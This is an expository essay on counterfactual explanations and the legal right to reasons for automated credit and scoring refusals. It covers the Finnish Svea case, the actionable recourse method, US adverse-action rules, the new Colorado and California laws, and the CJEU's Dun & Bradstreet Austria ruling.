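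Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later recommended that all banks take these views into account, and a Dutch regulator has also used the case. FIN-FSA added that a bank is responsible for its lending decisions whether it built the score itself or bought it. That matters here because AlgorithmWatch says the score came from an outside provider, while Sargeant and Magnusson say it was the company's own.

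The tribunal could have condemned the scoring system without knowing that a different sex or language would have changed this man's result. A list of the inputs was enough to show that Svea scored people by sex and language, and the lack of any individual assessment was a fault whatever his result. But the list would not have shown that sex and language made a difference in his case, since he might have been refused anyway. The counterfactual connected the system's general fault to his refusal. AlgorithmWatch reports that the tribunal found it remarkable that he would have got the loan as a woman or a Swedish speaker.

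It did not settle the legal question, though, because a flip on age would have had the same form, and the tribunal thought that age could sometimes be fair to consider.

The changes that would have flipped the decision were useless as advice because the man could not become a woman or acquire a different mother tongue. Many methods developed in research on counterfactual explanations would have excluded both changes.

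### Searching only for changes a person can make

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, set out to find changes that people could act on. They worked with linear models, such as the scorecard. With x again standing for a person's data, and a for a set of changes to it, the search is:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The first condition requires the changed data to get the favourable outcome. The second requires the changes to come from the action set A(x), which lists the changes this person could feasibly make. For an immutable feature such as age, the only entry is "no change". Some features can change in only one direction, such as education, since a person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one.

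Ustun and colleagues solve this as an integer program, a problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The woman from the scorecard has 8 points and needs 10. Her permitted changes might be €10,000 or €20,000 more income, for 2 or 4 points, and one or two more years in her job, for 1 or 2 points. Her missed payment stays as it is. Each option gets a variable that is 1 if she takes it and 0 if she doesn't. She may take at most one option per feature, and must gain at least 2 points. A standard solver then looks for the easiest combination. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

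The solver either finds the smallest permitted change that works or proves that none exists. The 2017 search can't prove this, because it follows slopes and may miss an answer. Ustun and colleagues make this criticism of Wachter and colleagues. They also claim that the 2017 method considers only changes observed in the training data, but that claim doesn't match the method's formula. The solver's proof holds only for linear models and for the set of actions someone specified. Ustun and colleagues say that approximating a more complex model with a linear one would lose the proof.

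To give people a choice, they repeat the search, each time forbidding the exact combinations of features already found, until they have enough answers or none remain. They call the resulting list a flipset. In their hypothetical example, an applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account. The scorecard woman's flipset would have three items: the €10,000 raise, two more years in the job, and the raise together with one more year. The third is reducible, but the procedure still lists it because it changes a different combination of features.

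"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" measures how hard a change is by how far it would move someone relative to other people. For flipsets it uses a logarithm, so moving up gets harder near the top. Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income cuts the share of people above you from 50% to 45%, while going from the 90th to the 95th cuts it from 10% to 5%. The second move counts as more than six times as hard as the first. By default, the same move counts as equally hard for every feature, but the paper suggests that an expert could adjust this.

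Their experiments showed that routine engineering choices can take away people's recourse. Using data on about 30,000 credit card customers, they trained a series of models with increasing pressure to use few features. Accuracy barely changed. Under the least pressure, everyone who was refused had a way to flip the decision, but under more pressure some people had none. The median person who still had one needed to shift some feature by at least 39 percentiles, up from at least 20. They traced the lost recourse to a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Because nobody can undo a past default, they suggested recording whether the person had defaulted recently instead.

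In a second experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data, as can happen when young adults have too little credit history to get loans. The median shift that young adults needed rose from 14 to 66 percentiles.

A permitted change may still be poor advice. In that experiment, one change listed for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. In another data set, an applicant who wanted to borrow $7,432 over 36 months could have borrowed $912 over seven months if they also got a telephone.

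### What the Finnish applicant would have been told

Svea's real point values are not in the published accounts, but invented ones can show what this method would have done. Suppose the cut-off is 10 and the man gets 2 points for being male, 2 for being a Finnish speaker, 1 for living in the countryside and 3 for being in his thirties, for a total of 8.

| Change to his data | New score | Result | Does the search consider it? |
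|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 10 | Loan | No |
| Swedish as mother tongue | 10 | Loan | No |
| Home in a town | 9 | Refusal | Yes |
| Age over fifty | 9 | Refusal | No |

The search holds sex, mother tongue and age fixed, and moving to town isn't enough to change the outcome, so the flipset is empty. If a home in town were worth one point more, the flipset would contain one change, moving to town. Either way, he wouldn't learn that the company had marked him down for being a man and for speaking Finnish. The second version is worse because it looks like a complete and helpful answer, and it would have confirmed his mistaken belief that the refusal was about his address.

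Ustun and colleagues point out that a lender that computes a flipset for every refused applicant will still learn from the first empty one that its model leaves some people without recourse. They also prove that a model using only immutable features denies recourse to everyone it refuses. Svea's score for a man with no payment defaults came close to that, since residence was the only entry he could change. But an empty flipset doesn't identify the feature responsible, and using a feature can be lawful even if it leaves people without recourse.

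Ustun and colleagues wrote that the changes in a flipset don't reflect the principal reasons for a prediction, and they argued that recourse should be a policy goal in its own right. They also imagined a person with 16 ways to flip a decision, 15 of them legally contestable, and suggested that the model itself might then be contestable. However, if the action set held protected attributes fixed, nobody would find flips that change them.

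An applicant deciding what to do next needs a search for counterfactual explanations that holds fixed what she can't change. If she is deciding whether to complain, the search must be free to change her sex, language and age, because the law may forbid the lender to rely on them.

Running both searches is technically easy because only the action set changes. Ustun and colleagues do something similar when they treat a feature first as changeable and then as fixed, to see how much recourse depends on it. But a lender has good reason to send customers the first result and little reason to run the second search. In Finland, only an official investigation revealed that changing the applicant's sex or language would have flipped the decision.

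Even a search that is free to change sex can miss its effect if it changes only one attribute at a time. Such a search would find the discrimination in the first man's file, but not in the file of every applicant it affects. Suppose a second man has the same profile, except that he is in his early twenties and gets 1 point for age instead of 3, for a total of 6. He would have 8 points as a woman and also 8 as a Swedish speaker, so neither change alone gets him the loan, although each attribute lowers his score by as much as it lowered the first man's. Making both changes raises his score to 10 and gets him the loan, so they are an irreducible pair.

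### Attributes that stand in for others

Like the flips that included race in the law-student network, a flip on sex alone proves that the system used that entry, because nothing else in the file changed. This is close to the British test for direct discrimination, in which, according to Sargeant and Magnusson, a court would ask whether the person would have had the same decision but for the protected characteristic. The lender's intentions don't matter, and British law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination, with exceptions such as using age to price financial risk.

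Deleting the entry for sex prevents such flips but may leave the unequal treatment in place, because other features can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about sex. British courts have treated the statutory retirement age as an exact proxy for sex, because it used to differ between men and women. If a score with no entry for sex gave points for having reached that age, changing the retirement entry would reverse some decisions, but the applicant would have to know the pension rules to see the connection to sex.

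Most proxies are less exact. Suppose Svea had dropped mother tongue and scored people only by where they lived. A coastal town has 90 applicants who speak Swedish and 10 who speak Finnish, and an inland town has the reverse. If the company lent to everyone on the coast and nobody inland, it would approve 90% of the Swedish speakers and 10% of the Finnish speakers. Yet changing only an applicant's mother tongue would never change the result. In the real case, MTV Uutiset reported, the Ombudsman warned that unequal treatment by place of residence could also allow indirect discrimination, for example by ethnic origin.

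Ustun and colleagues found the same problem in data on 1,000 German borrowers. They left sex out of the model, so changing only a borrower's sex could never change the prediction. When they compared men and women with the same repayment outcome and similar predicted risk, the difficulty of reversing a refusal could still differ between the sexes. The comparison split a small number of borrowers into many groups, so it is better evidence that such gaps can occur than of how large they are.

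When changing a possible proxy flips the outcome, the result is also hard to interpret, as Sargeant and Magnusson illustrate with postcodes. An insurer covering homes against floods has a good reason to look at a postcode, because it carries information about rivers and terrain. A university choosing students does not, and there the postcode is probably a proxy for race or social class. "You would have been accepted at a different address" could be true in both cases.

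In Britain, a lender discriminates indirectly if it uses a neutral-looking feature that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it can show that doing so is a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim. Evidence for such a claim usually comes from comparing results across groups, which requires the records of many applicants, including their sex or mother tongue. A person refused a loan normally has only her own record. A lender can also train a model to look fair in tests on individual files when it isn't.

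## Notices of reasons for refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US federal law against discrimination in lending, gives refused applicants a right to the reasons. A US lender therefore could not lawfully have told a customer, as Svea did, that refusing him credit needed no justification. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to state specific principal reasons. A lender can't say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Congress also hoped that the notices would teach people about credit. Barocas and colleagues quote a 1976 prediction from the Act's legislative history that refused applicants would learn "where and how their credit status is deficient".

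The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see why a factor such as the age of her car matters. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

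These rules also cover decisions that a program and a person make together. If the applicant fails the scorecard, the reasons must come from the scorecard. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If one fact, such as a past bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact.

A refused applicant may also receive a second list of factors, which explains her credit score. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used the score must disclose it. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) requires the notice to give the score, the range of possible scores, and up to four key factors that lowered it. Suppose a credit bureau marked her down for having too many credit cards, but the lender refused her because she had once missed a payment to that lender. The credit cards would be a key factor in her score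 but not the reason for the refusal. The CFPB says that disclosing the key factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons.

### Choosing reasons by comparison with an average

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both report the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for those factors. One method uses the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the cut-off, and the other uses the average among all applicants. A lender may use another method if its results are substantially similar to those of either.

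Suppose that applicants just above the scorecard's cut-off average 9 points for income, −0.6 for missed payments and 2 for years in the job, and that the averages for all applicants are 10, −1.8 and 3.4.

| Factor | Her points | Compared with applicants just above the cut-off | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 8 | −1 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −3 | −2.4 | −1.2 |
| Years in the job | 3 | +1 | −0.4 |

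Compared with applicants who just passed, she falls furthest short on missed payments, so the lender tells her "missed payment". On the original spreads, the smallest change that would flip the decision is two more years in her job. But her three years are already above the average for applicants who just passed, so a lender using this method would not mention time in the job.

Both answers are correct. Her total of 8 points is 2.4 below the group's average of 10.4. The comparison divides that gap among the factors, with 1 point lost on income, 2.4 lost on the missed payment and 1 gained on the job. The search for a flip finds the smallest change that would take her over the cut-off, which may be a change to a factor on which she already does well.

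If the lender compares her with all applicants instead, her main reason becomes income. The commentary allows either method, so the lender can decide which of the two reasons she hears about first. The lender could list both, but the commentary sets no minimum shortfall for a reason to count as principal. The commentary also lets lenders calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it. A lender that updates its averages every year could give her a different reason next year, even if her file and the scorecard stayed the same. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether firms use either method.

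A lender that reported only the factor changed in the smallest flip would take a legal risk. That factor, years in the job, ranks last in one comparison and is a strength in the other, and the commentary forbids omitting any principal reason.

### Models that award no points

Both methods rely on each factor adding its own points to the score. A neural network has no such points, because the effect of income on its output may depend on everything else in the applicant's file. The lender has to estimate each factor's contribution, perhaps with SHAP, and the estimate may not reflect how the model produced its output.

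The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that a lender still owes an applicant specific and accurate reasons for a refusal when its algorithm is too complex for it to identify them. A later circular, 2023-03, warned lenders using the checklists in the regulation's sample forms not to tick the nearest box when the real reason was missing from the list. The regulation's appendix already describes these forms as illustrative and possibly unsuitable for some lenders.

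The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The 2022 circular is listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, and the 2023 one is in the list reproduced in the accounting firm Forvis Mazars's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025). The National Consumer Law Center points out that the agency did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its withdrawal notice. The agency mainly cited its new policy of not issuing guidance. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the CFPB is still reviewing its guidance, so the withdrawal may not be permanent.

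The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties to applicants, because the circulars only interpreted the Act and the regulation. The Act, the regulation and the commentary with its two methods all remain in force. An applicant's lawyer can still argue that none of them makes an exception for complex models, but can no longer cite current CFPB guidance that says so.

### What flips and listed reasons both assume

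Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations and principal reasons are useful only under assumptions that lenders rarely check. One is that changing an entry in the file corresponds to something a person can do. On the version of the scorecard that counts income euro by euro, the explanation gives €10,000 as the extra income the woman needs. That figure is right only if nothing else changes, but both ways she might raise her income also change her years in the job. If she waits a year for a raise from her employer, the extra year earns her a point and she needs only €5,000. If she moves to a new employer, her years in the job reset and she needs €25,000.

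Another assumption, which also underlies the 2017 distance, is that other applicants' records are enough to put euros and years on one scale. Barocas and colleagues think principal reasons depend on this assumption too. That seems right for a neural network but less so for a scorecard, where the points already provide a common scale. Barocas and colleagues also observe that advice should mention what the applicant can easily change, but a justification may need to include things the applicant can't change.

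Both kinds of explanation also leave out how a change would affect the rest of the applicant's life. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance is unlikely to turn it down because a lender listed "length of employment". A raise would improve the woman's life well beyond this loan, so she may prefer it to waiting two years, even if it is the bigger change by the lender's distance measure. A lender's omissions can also hurt an applicant. If the lender mentions only her income and debts, she may change jobs to earn more without knowing that the lender also counts years in the job.

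The model may not behave as the explanation implies. It may change before the applicant reapplies, or it may not be monotonic, meaning that moving an entry in the recommended direction does not always help. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favors people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. An applicant who was told "length of employment" could not tell whether hers was too short or too long, and if she decided to wait before reapplying, she could wait too long. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who would accept only a cheap loan learns nothing useful from a change that would have got her an expensive one.

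The lender therefore has to choose which interest rate to explain. It could ask the applicant, guess what is good for her, or pick the rate that earns it the most, and each choice would produce a valid flip. Tailoring the explanation to her life would require the lender to know about her health, her family and her plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because an explanation meant to increase her autonomy would take away some of her privacy.

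### How far these objections can be met

Some of the assumptions do little harm once the lender states them. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) defines a counterfactual explanation relative to other named variables, so the explanation includes its assumptions. The lender could tell the woman that €10,000 more would be enough if she stayed with her employer and missed no further payments. That one added clause would warn her about the new job.

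A lender can also list several changes that would each reverse a refusal and let the applicant choose among them, since she knows her own life better than the lender does. Barocas and colleagues consider this and similar tools among the most promising approaches. The consumer finance company Credit Karma already offers a simulator that shows people how changes might affect their credit score. But every answer an applicant receives reveals something about the model. Someone who could submit unlimited invented files to the scorecard would need only a couple of dozen to work out how a missed payment trades off against income and years in the job. Lenders that worry about rivals and cheats are unlikely to allow that, but listing three changes in a refusal letter would reveal much less. Such lists also have limits. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) found that the concise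 kinds of counterfactual do not exist for every decision, while the kinds that always exist can be numerous.

None of this removes the lender's discretion. At a minimum, Barocas and colleagues want the law to require lenders to disclose how they generate explanations. This would make it harder for a lender to switch methods when one produced an awkward explanation, though it would not settle which average or distance is right. They also suggest exploring a fiduciary duty, like the one lawyers owe their clients, that would oblige lenders to explain in the applicant's interest. That seems harder to achieve, since lenders would owe loyalty to applicants while earning income from the interest they pay.

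The simplest improvement may be to give both explanations, one for disputing the refusal and one for planning the next application. Much of the criticism applies to using one short statement for both.

### Colorado's new notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit. People refused a job or a flat have narrower federal rights, mainly when the decision relied on a consumer report. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers those decisions too, along with education, insurance, health care and public benefits. It became law on 14 May 2026, replacing a 2024 act that never took effect. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in which an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

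A business that makes such a decision against someone must send her three things within 30 days:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it
- instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and to ask for a human review, which the business must provide if it is commercially reasonable

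The Act does not list the reasons for the decision among these. It mentions "principal factors" only in its definition of a proper human review, which requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand them.

The Colorado Department of Law included the missing duty in its draft rules for implementing the Act. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require businesses to give the principal reasons "with specificity". A business could not just refer to its internal standards, but "credit score and length of employment" would be enough. If a reason rested on an inference, such as a guess about an applicant's social class from her job history and address, the business would have to disclose the inference and the data behind it. If a reason rested on a risk score, the business would have to tell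 her the score. A business that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The CFPB's withdrawn 2022 circular took a similar position on lenders.

Two parts of the draft come close to requiring businesses to tell people what change would have reversed a refusal. A business that refused someone because her information was incomplete would have to say what else it needed. A business would also have to disclose any factor that led to automatic refusal. In the draft's example, a housing charity tells an applicant that her income is above its $75,000 limit, so she can work out what would have changed the result. The draft has no similar requirement for a score that weighs many factors together.

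The adopted rules may not contain the August wording. The department issued a new draft on 6 October that changed the contents of these notices, according to the National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026), and adopted its rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) describes duties in the adopted version to disclose, correct data, offer human review and document refusals of review. The article does not mention counterfactuals or consistency tests.

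Colorado's law adds little to the reasons that lenders already give for refusing a loan. A lender's federal notice also counts under state law if it meets the state's requirements. Under the August draft, the lender would only have to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The law may help people refused a public benefit less than its list of covered areas suggests, because the department's October cover letter says that the Act does not apply to state and local governments (Mondaq, *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules*, 2026).

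Nobody can yet say when enforcement will begin. Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court (*xAI v. Weiser*). According to the *Colorado ADMT Act Update* of 27 November 2026, by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after the adoption of the rules, to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. He has said that he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement would not bind the attorney general later.

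Refused applicants cannot sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must normally give a business 60 days to fix a violation he thinks can be fixed, unless the business broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

### California and Connecticut

California's rules on automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. They apply only where technology will "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making, as the technology industry group CCIA (2026) noted when it urged Colorado to raise its own threshold. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, adds that many systems may fall outside the rules because the underlying privacy law has a limited scope. Where the rules apply, a person can ask the business why it used the system, how the system's logic turned her personal information into an output about her, and how the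 business used that output in its decision. Identifying a change that flips the outcome could help answer the question about logic, but the rules do not require the business to provide one.

Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 began to impose duties on 1 October 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that one of them requires employers to disclose whether large layoffs involved AI in the formal notices they file beforehand. Employers do not have to explain why a particular worker lost a job, so this duty requires neither a counterfactual nor a check on consistency.

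### Accuracy without a test

The federal rules, Colorado's Act and the August draft's provisions on notices don't require a lender to state a change that would have flipped the decision, or to check that near-identical applicants get the same explanation. The federal rules do require accurate reasons, however, and a regulator could compare near-identical applicants to look for inaccurate ones. On a scorecard, two applicants with the same points on every factor have the same shortfalls against the same averages. If one is told "missed payment" and the other "income", the lender either changed its method or its averages between the two cases, or didn't follow them.

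A regulator could run this check only if the lender had kept the right records. Colorado requires businesses to keep, for at least three years, whatever records are reasonably necessary to show compliance. Under the law, these may include the system's version numbers, but businesses are not expressly required to record the averages or the method they used to choose the reasons.

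## Dun and Bradstreet Austria and the European right to an explanation

A dispute in Vienna over a mobile phone contract produced a list of the records needed for such a check. A phone company refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The dispute led to the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of 27 February 2025, on what people in the European Union can demand to know about automated decisions.

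CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the right of access to one's own data in Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. The firm had already told her a score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that its trade secrets meant it owed her nothing more. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the score had come about. The decision became final, but the firm told her nothing further, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, concluded that the firm had done enough. CK then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court.

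The judges there noticed a bigger problem, which was that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had refused her based on an assessment that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. Asking the firm for the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal would have exposed this contradiction immediately, since a person with that score needs no change.

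### The expert's list

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm had to hand over. As a hypothetical, suppose the firm takes the three facts about a customer that the expert gave as examples, turns each into a value between 0 and 100, and averages them. Suppose also that the phone company accepts anyone with an average of 50 or more.

| What the expert asked for | In the invented example |
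|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor | Age 34, female, an address in a certain district |
| The mathematical formula | The average of the three values |
| The value CK got for each factor | 30 for age, 65 for sex, 40 for address |
| The intervals within which different data earn the same value | Ages 25 to 34 earn 30, ages 35 to 49 earn 60, and so on |

Her score is 45, so the phone company refuses her. "Equal weighting" would describe the rule accurately, because each factor counts for a third, but it would not tell her which factor lowered her score. She could recalculate the score with the first three items on the list, but she needs the intervals to see what would have changed it. If she were 35, she would have got 60 for age and an overall score of 55.

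The intervals also show which other customers are comparable with CK. A 26-year-old woman in the same district gets the same three values, so under this rule she must also score 45. The eight-year age difference between them doesn't affect the score, but CK would get the contract once she reached her next birthday.

The expert also asked for a list of the scores that the firm had produced under the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after CK's, so that she could verify all this. The list would allow the near-duplicate test to be run on real customers instead of altered copies of one file. If it includes another woman under 35 from CK's district with a score of 62, either the firm used some factor that it has not disclosed or it did not apply its rule to everyone. Limiting the list to a single calculation rule matters because a model that the firm had retrained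 in between could give two similar people different scores without any inconsistency.

The scores alone would not show much, since CK would also need the values behind each one. The Vienna court seems to have understood that providing those values meant disclosing facts about other people. It asked whether the firm could give such data only to a judge, or to CK in disguised form.

It also agreed with the expert that no one could verify the consistency and accuracy of an explanation without this minimum. It feared that otherwise any company could give false information and the right of access would be useless.

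### The firm that scores and the company that refuses

The phone company, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. The GDPR's right to information about the logic involved is aimed at decisions "based solely on automated processing", which Article 22 restricts. A customer could therefore be left without an explanation if the company that refused her knew only her score and the company that knew the scoring rule claimed to have made no decision. The Finnish lender Svea had likewise pointed to a rating from a scoring service.

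The Court of Justice closed most of this gap on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding*, a case about a German credit agency. According to a Dutch government letter to parliament, the Court ruled that if the decision on someone's application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, there is an automated decision under Article 22, even if a human takes the final step. The Court had paused CK's case until it decided *SCHUFA*. It then asked the Vienna court whether its questions still needed answers, and the Vienna court said they did.

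### Procedure and principles actually applied

The Court of Justice started from the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ across the GDPR's language versions. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. In German and English, the word can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it is worth having. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other, so a company has to satisfy all of them. It treated "logic" the same way. The Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles, and the Court included both in its ruling.

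The Court then considered the purpose of the information. Article 22 lets a person give her point of view and contest an automated decision, and the Court reasoned that she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. It concluded in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. This settled that the GDPR contains a binding right to an explanation, contrary to the view Wachter and colleagues took in 2017.

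Under paragraphs 58 to 61, she can demand that the company explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining. The CFPB told American lenders something similar before it withdrew its circular.

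The word "actually" matters most for a person in CK's position because it requires the explanation to match the method the company used. A company that describes one rule and uses another has not complied, however clear its explanation is.

### What the Court said about counterfactuals

The Court mentioned counterfactuals in only one sentence, in paragraph 62. It wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find an explanation clear enough if the firm told her "the extent to which" different data about her would have changed the outcome.

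That sentence describes a counterfactual explanation without using the name, and companies that already produce them will welcome it. But the Court said only that a national judge could accept such an explanation. It did not require companies to give one, or entitle CK to insist on one if the firm preferred another clear explanation. The Court's use of "inter alia" also leaves room for other forms.

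Even a judge who favours counterfactual explanations might find a single minimal flip insufficient. In the invented example, the firm could tell CK that she would have got the contract at 35. This is valid and shows that the firm used her age, but not that it also used her sex and her address. Under paragraph 61, she must be able to understand which data the firm used. The phrase "the extent to which" also seems to require an explanation of how the result changes as the data change, and one flip shows little of that. A cautious company would probably list all the data it used and then give several changes that would each have reversed the refusal, such as being 35 or living at an address worth 55 points instead of 40.

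The Court did not discuss how to measure the size of a change, how to choose among several changes, or whether customers with nearly identical data must receive the same explanation. A European company has about as much freedom on these questions as an American lender has in choosing between two averages.

### Can the customer check it?

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether information is meaningful only if the recipient can tell that it is accurate, meaning that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice did not answer with a clear yes or no.

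The Court first considered the accuracy of the personal data used in the decision. It said in paragraph 63 that CK can check those data under the general right of access in Article 15, but not under the right to an explanation. Checking the data would help her find a wrong date of birth, but not find out that the firm had described the wrong rule.

The Court then addressed the conflict between CK's good score and the bad result. If the firm had failed to give CK the profile it made for the phone company, she could obtain that profile through the right of access. If the "actual" profiling had come out differently from the "equal weighting" version, the firm would have to explain how it reached the actual result, including the difference between the two. This is a gain for CK, but she must still rely on a second explanation from the firm whose first one was apparently untrue. The Court neither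 adopted the expert's list of scores nor rejected it.

Before the Court ruled, its adviser on the case, Advocate General Jean Richard de la Tour, published an opinion that went further than the judgment. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, reports his view that the explanation should let a person objectively verify the "consistency and causal link" between the result and the method and criteria used to reach it. The Court cited his opinion with approval on several other points, including the right to an explanation itself, but not on this one.

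*A Procedural Sedative* (2025), an article in a Dutch data protection journal, ranks the right to an explanation among the most important remedies people have for contesting AI, but argues that EU law doesn't entitle them to an accurate one. Methods for interpreting an opaque model can produce several contradictory explanations, and if the company may leave out technical information, outsiders will struggle to assess the one it chose. The article argues that organisations would do better to make high-stakes decisions with simpler models that nobody needs to interpret afterwards.

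This objection goes slightly too far as a reading of the judgment, because a company would break the law by explaining a procedure it did not apply. The objection is much stronger as a point about proof. CK had grounds for suspicion only because the score she received so obviously contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a poor score and a plausible but wrong account of its reasons, she could not have told from the letter that the account was wrong.

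Counterfactuals are easy to test, an advantage the Court did not mention. A court expert would need only one run of the system version that scored CK to test the claim that she would have got the contract at 35. The test would not show that other customers got the same treatment, but it would expose a made-up explanation.

### Secrets go to a judge

There are fair reasons not to send CK everything on the expert's list. Many customers could do little with a formula and several pages of intervals, and might struggle to find the one line that mattered to them. The list of scores concerns other customers, who have their own data protection rights. The firm also has a legitimate interest in protecting its scoring rule. EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is not generally known or readily accessible in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken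 reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring rule could meet that definition, and competitors might copy one that leaked. A company might also worry that applicants will tailor their answers once they know which ones earn more points, although this is little concern for a factor such as date of birth.

Under Austrian law, people had, as a rule, no right of access if it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held in paragraph 75 that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. Under paragraphs 74 and 76, a company that believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Following an earlier case, the Court allowed for full or partial disclosure and repeated that the outcome should not be a refusal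 to provide any information at all.

This takes the decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it. It may also offer a way to verify an explanation without publishing the rule. The Vienna court had suggested that a judge or authority could check the accuracy of the firm's information in confidence. The Court of Justice told judges and authorities to balance the interests. It did not expressly tell them to check whether the explanation was true, but nothing in the judgment prevents them from doing so. Data protection authorities already have the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, and their staff are bound to secrecy. An authority could take the formula, the intervals and a year of scores, run the expert's comparison itself, and give CK the short explanation with its finding that the explanation was accurate.

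That arrangement would answer most of the worries about intelligibility and secrecy, but it would do little to reduce the effort involved. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling in Luxembourg, after which the case went back to Vienna. The contract was worth €120 a year, and most people denied one like it will look for another phone company instead of going to court.

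### The Dutch draft guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published draft guidance on 21 April 2026 that tries to turn the ruling into instructions. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), the 31-page draft would require organisations to give people a general explanation, usually before any decision, and a specific one on request. The specific explanation would cover the personal data used as factors, the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor and any intermediate scores, and how the data led to the outcome. Organisations would normally have a month to answer, with two more months allowed in complex cases.

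Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes a layered format. The customer first sees a short overview of her rights and the most relevant data, and can click through to an explanation of the decision about her. This is a sensible way around the dilemma in paragraph 59 of the ruling, because it makes the detail available without burying the part most people want.

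The AP sorts models by how easily people can understand them. The easiest are small rule-based systems, small decision trees and simple formulas. Its example is a formula that predicts the price of a house in Groningen as €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre. The predicted price of a 60-square-metre house is €400,000, and 10 more square metres would raise it to €450,000. Ten square metres add the same €50,000 to the predicted price of any house, so this kind of explanation must also hold for near-duplicates.

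The middle group is larger models that extra techniques can make transparent. The AP names two kinds of technique. One estimates how much each factor contributed, using tools such as SHAP and LIME. The other is the counterfactual, which Hogan Lovells calls a comparative explanation and which shows how the data would have to change to get a different outcome. The AP therefore treats counterfactuals as one option, much as the Court did. It also points to an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the individual to "control" it (PPC Land's English wording; the Dutch word was probably *controleren*, to check). Organisations may therefore have to add other information.

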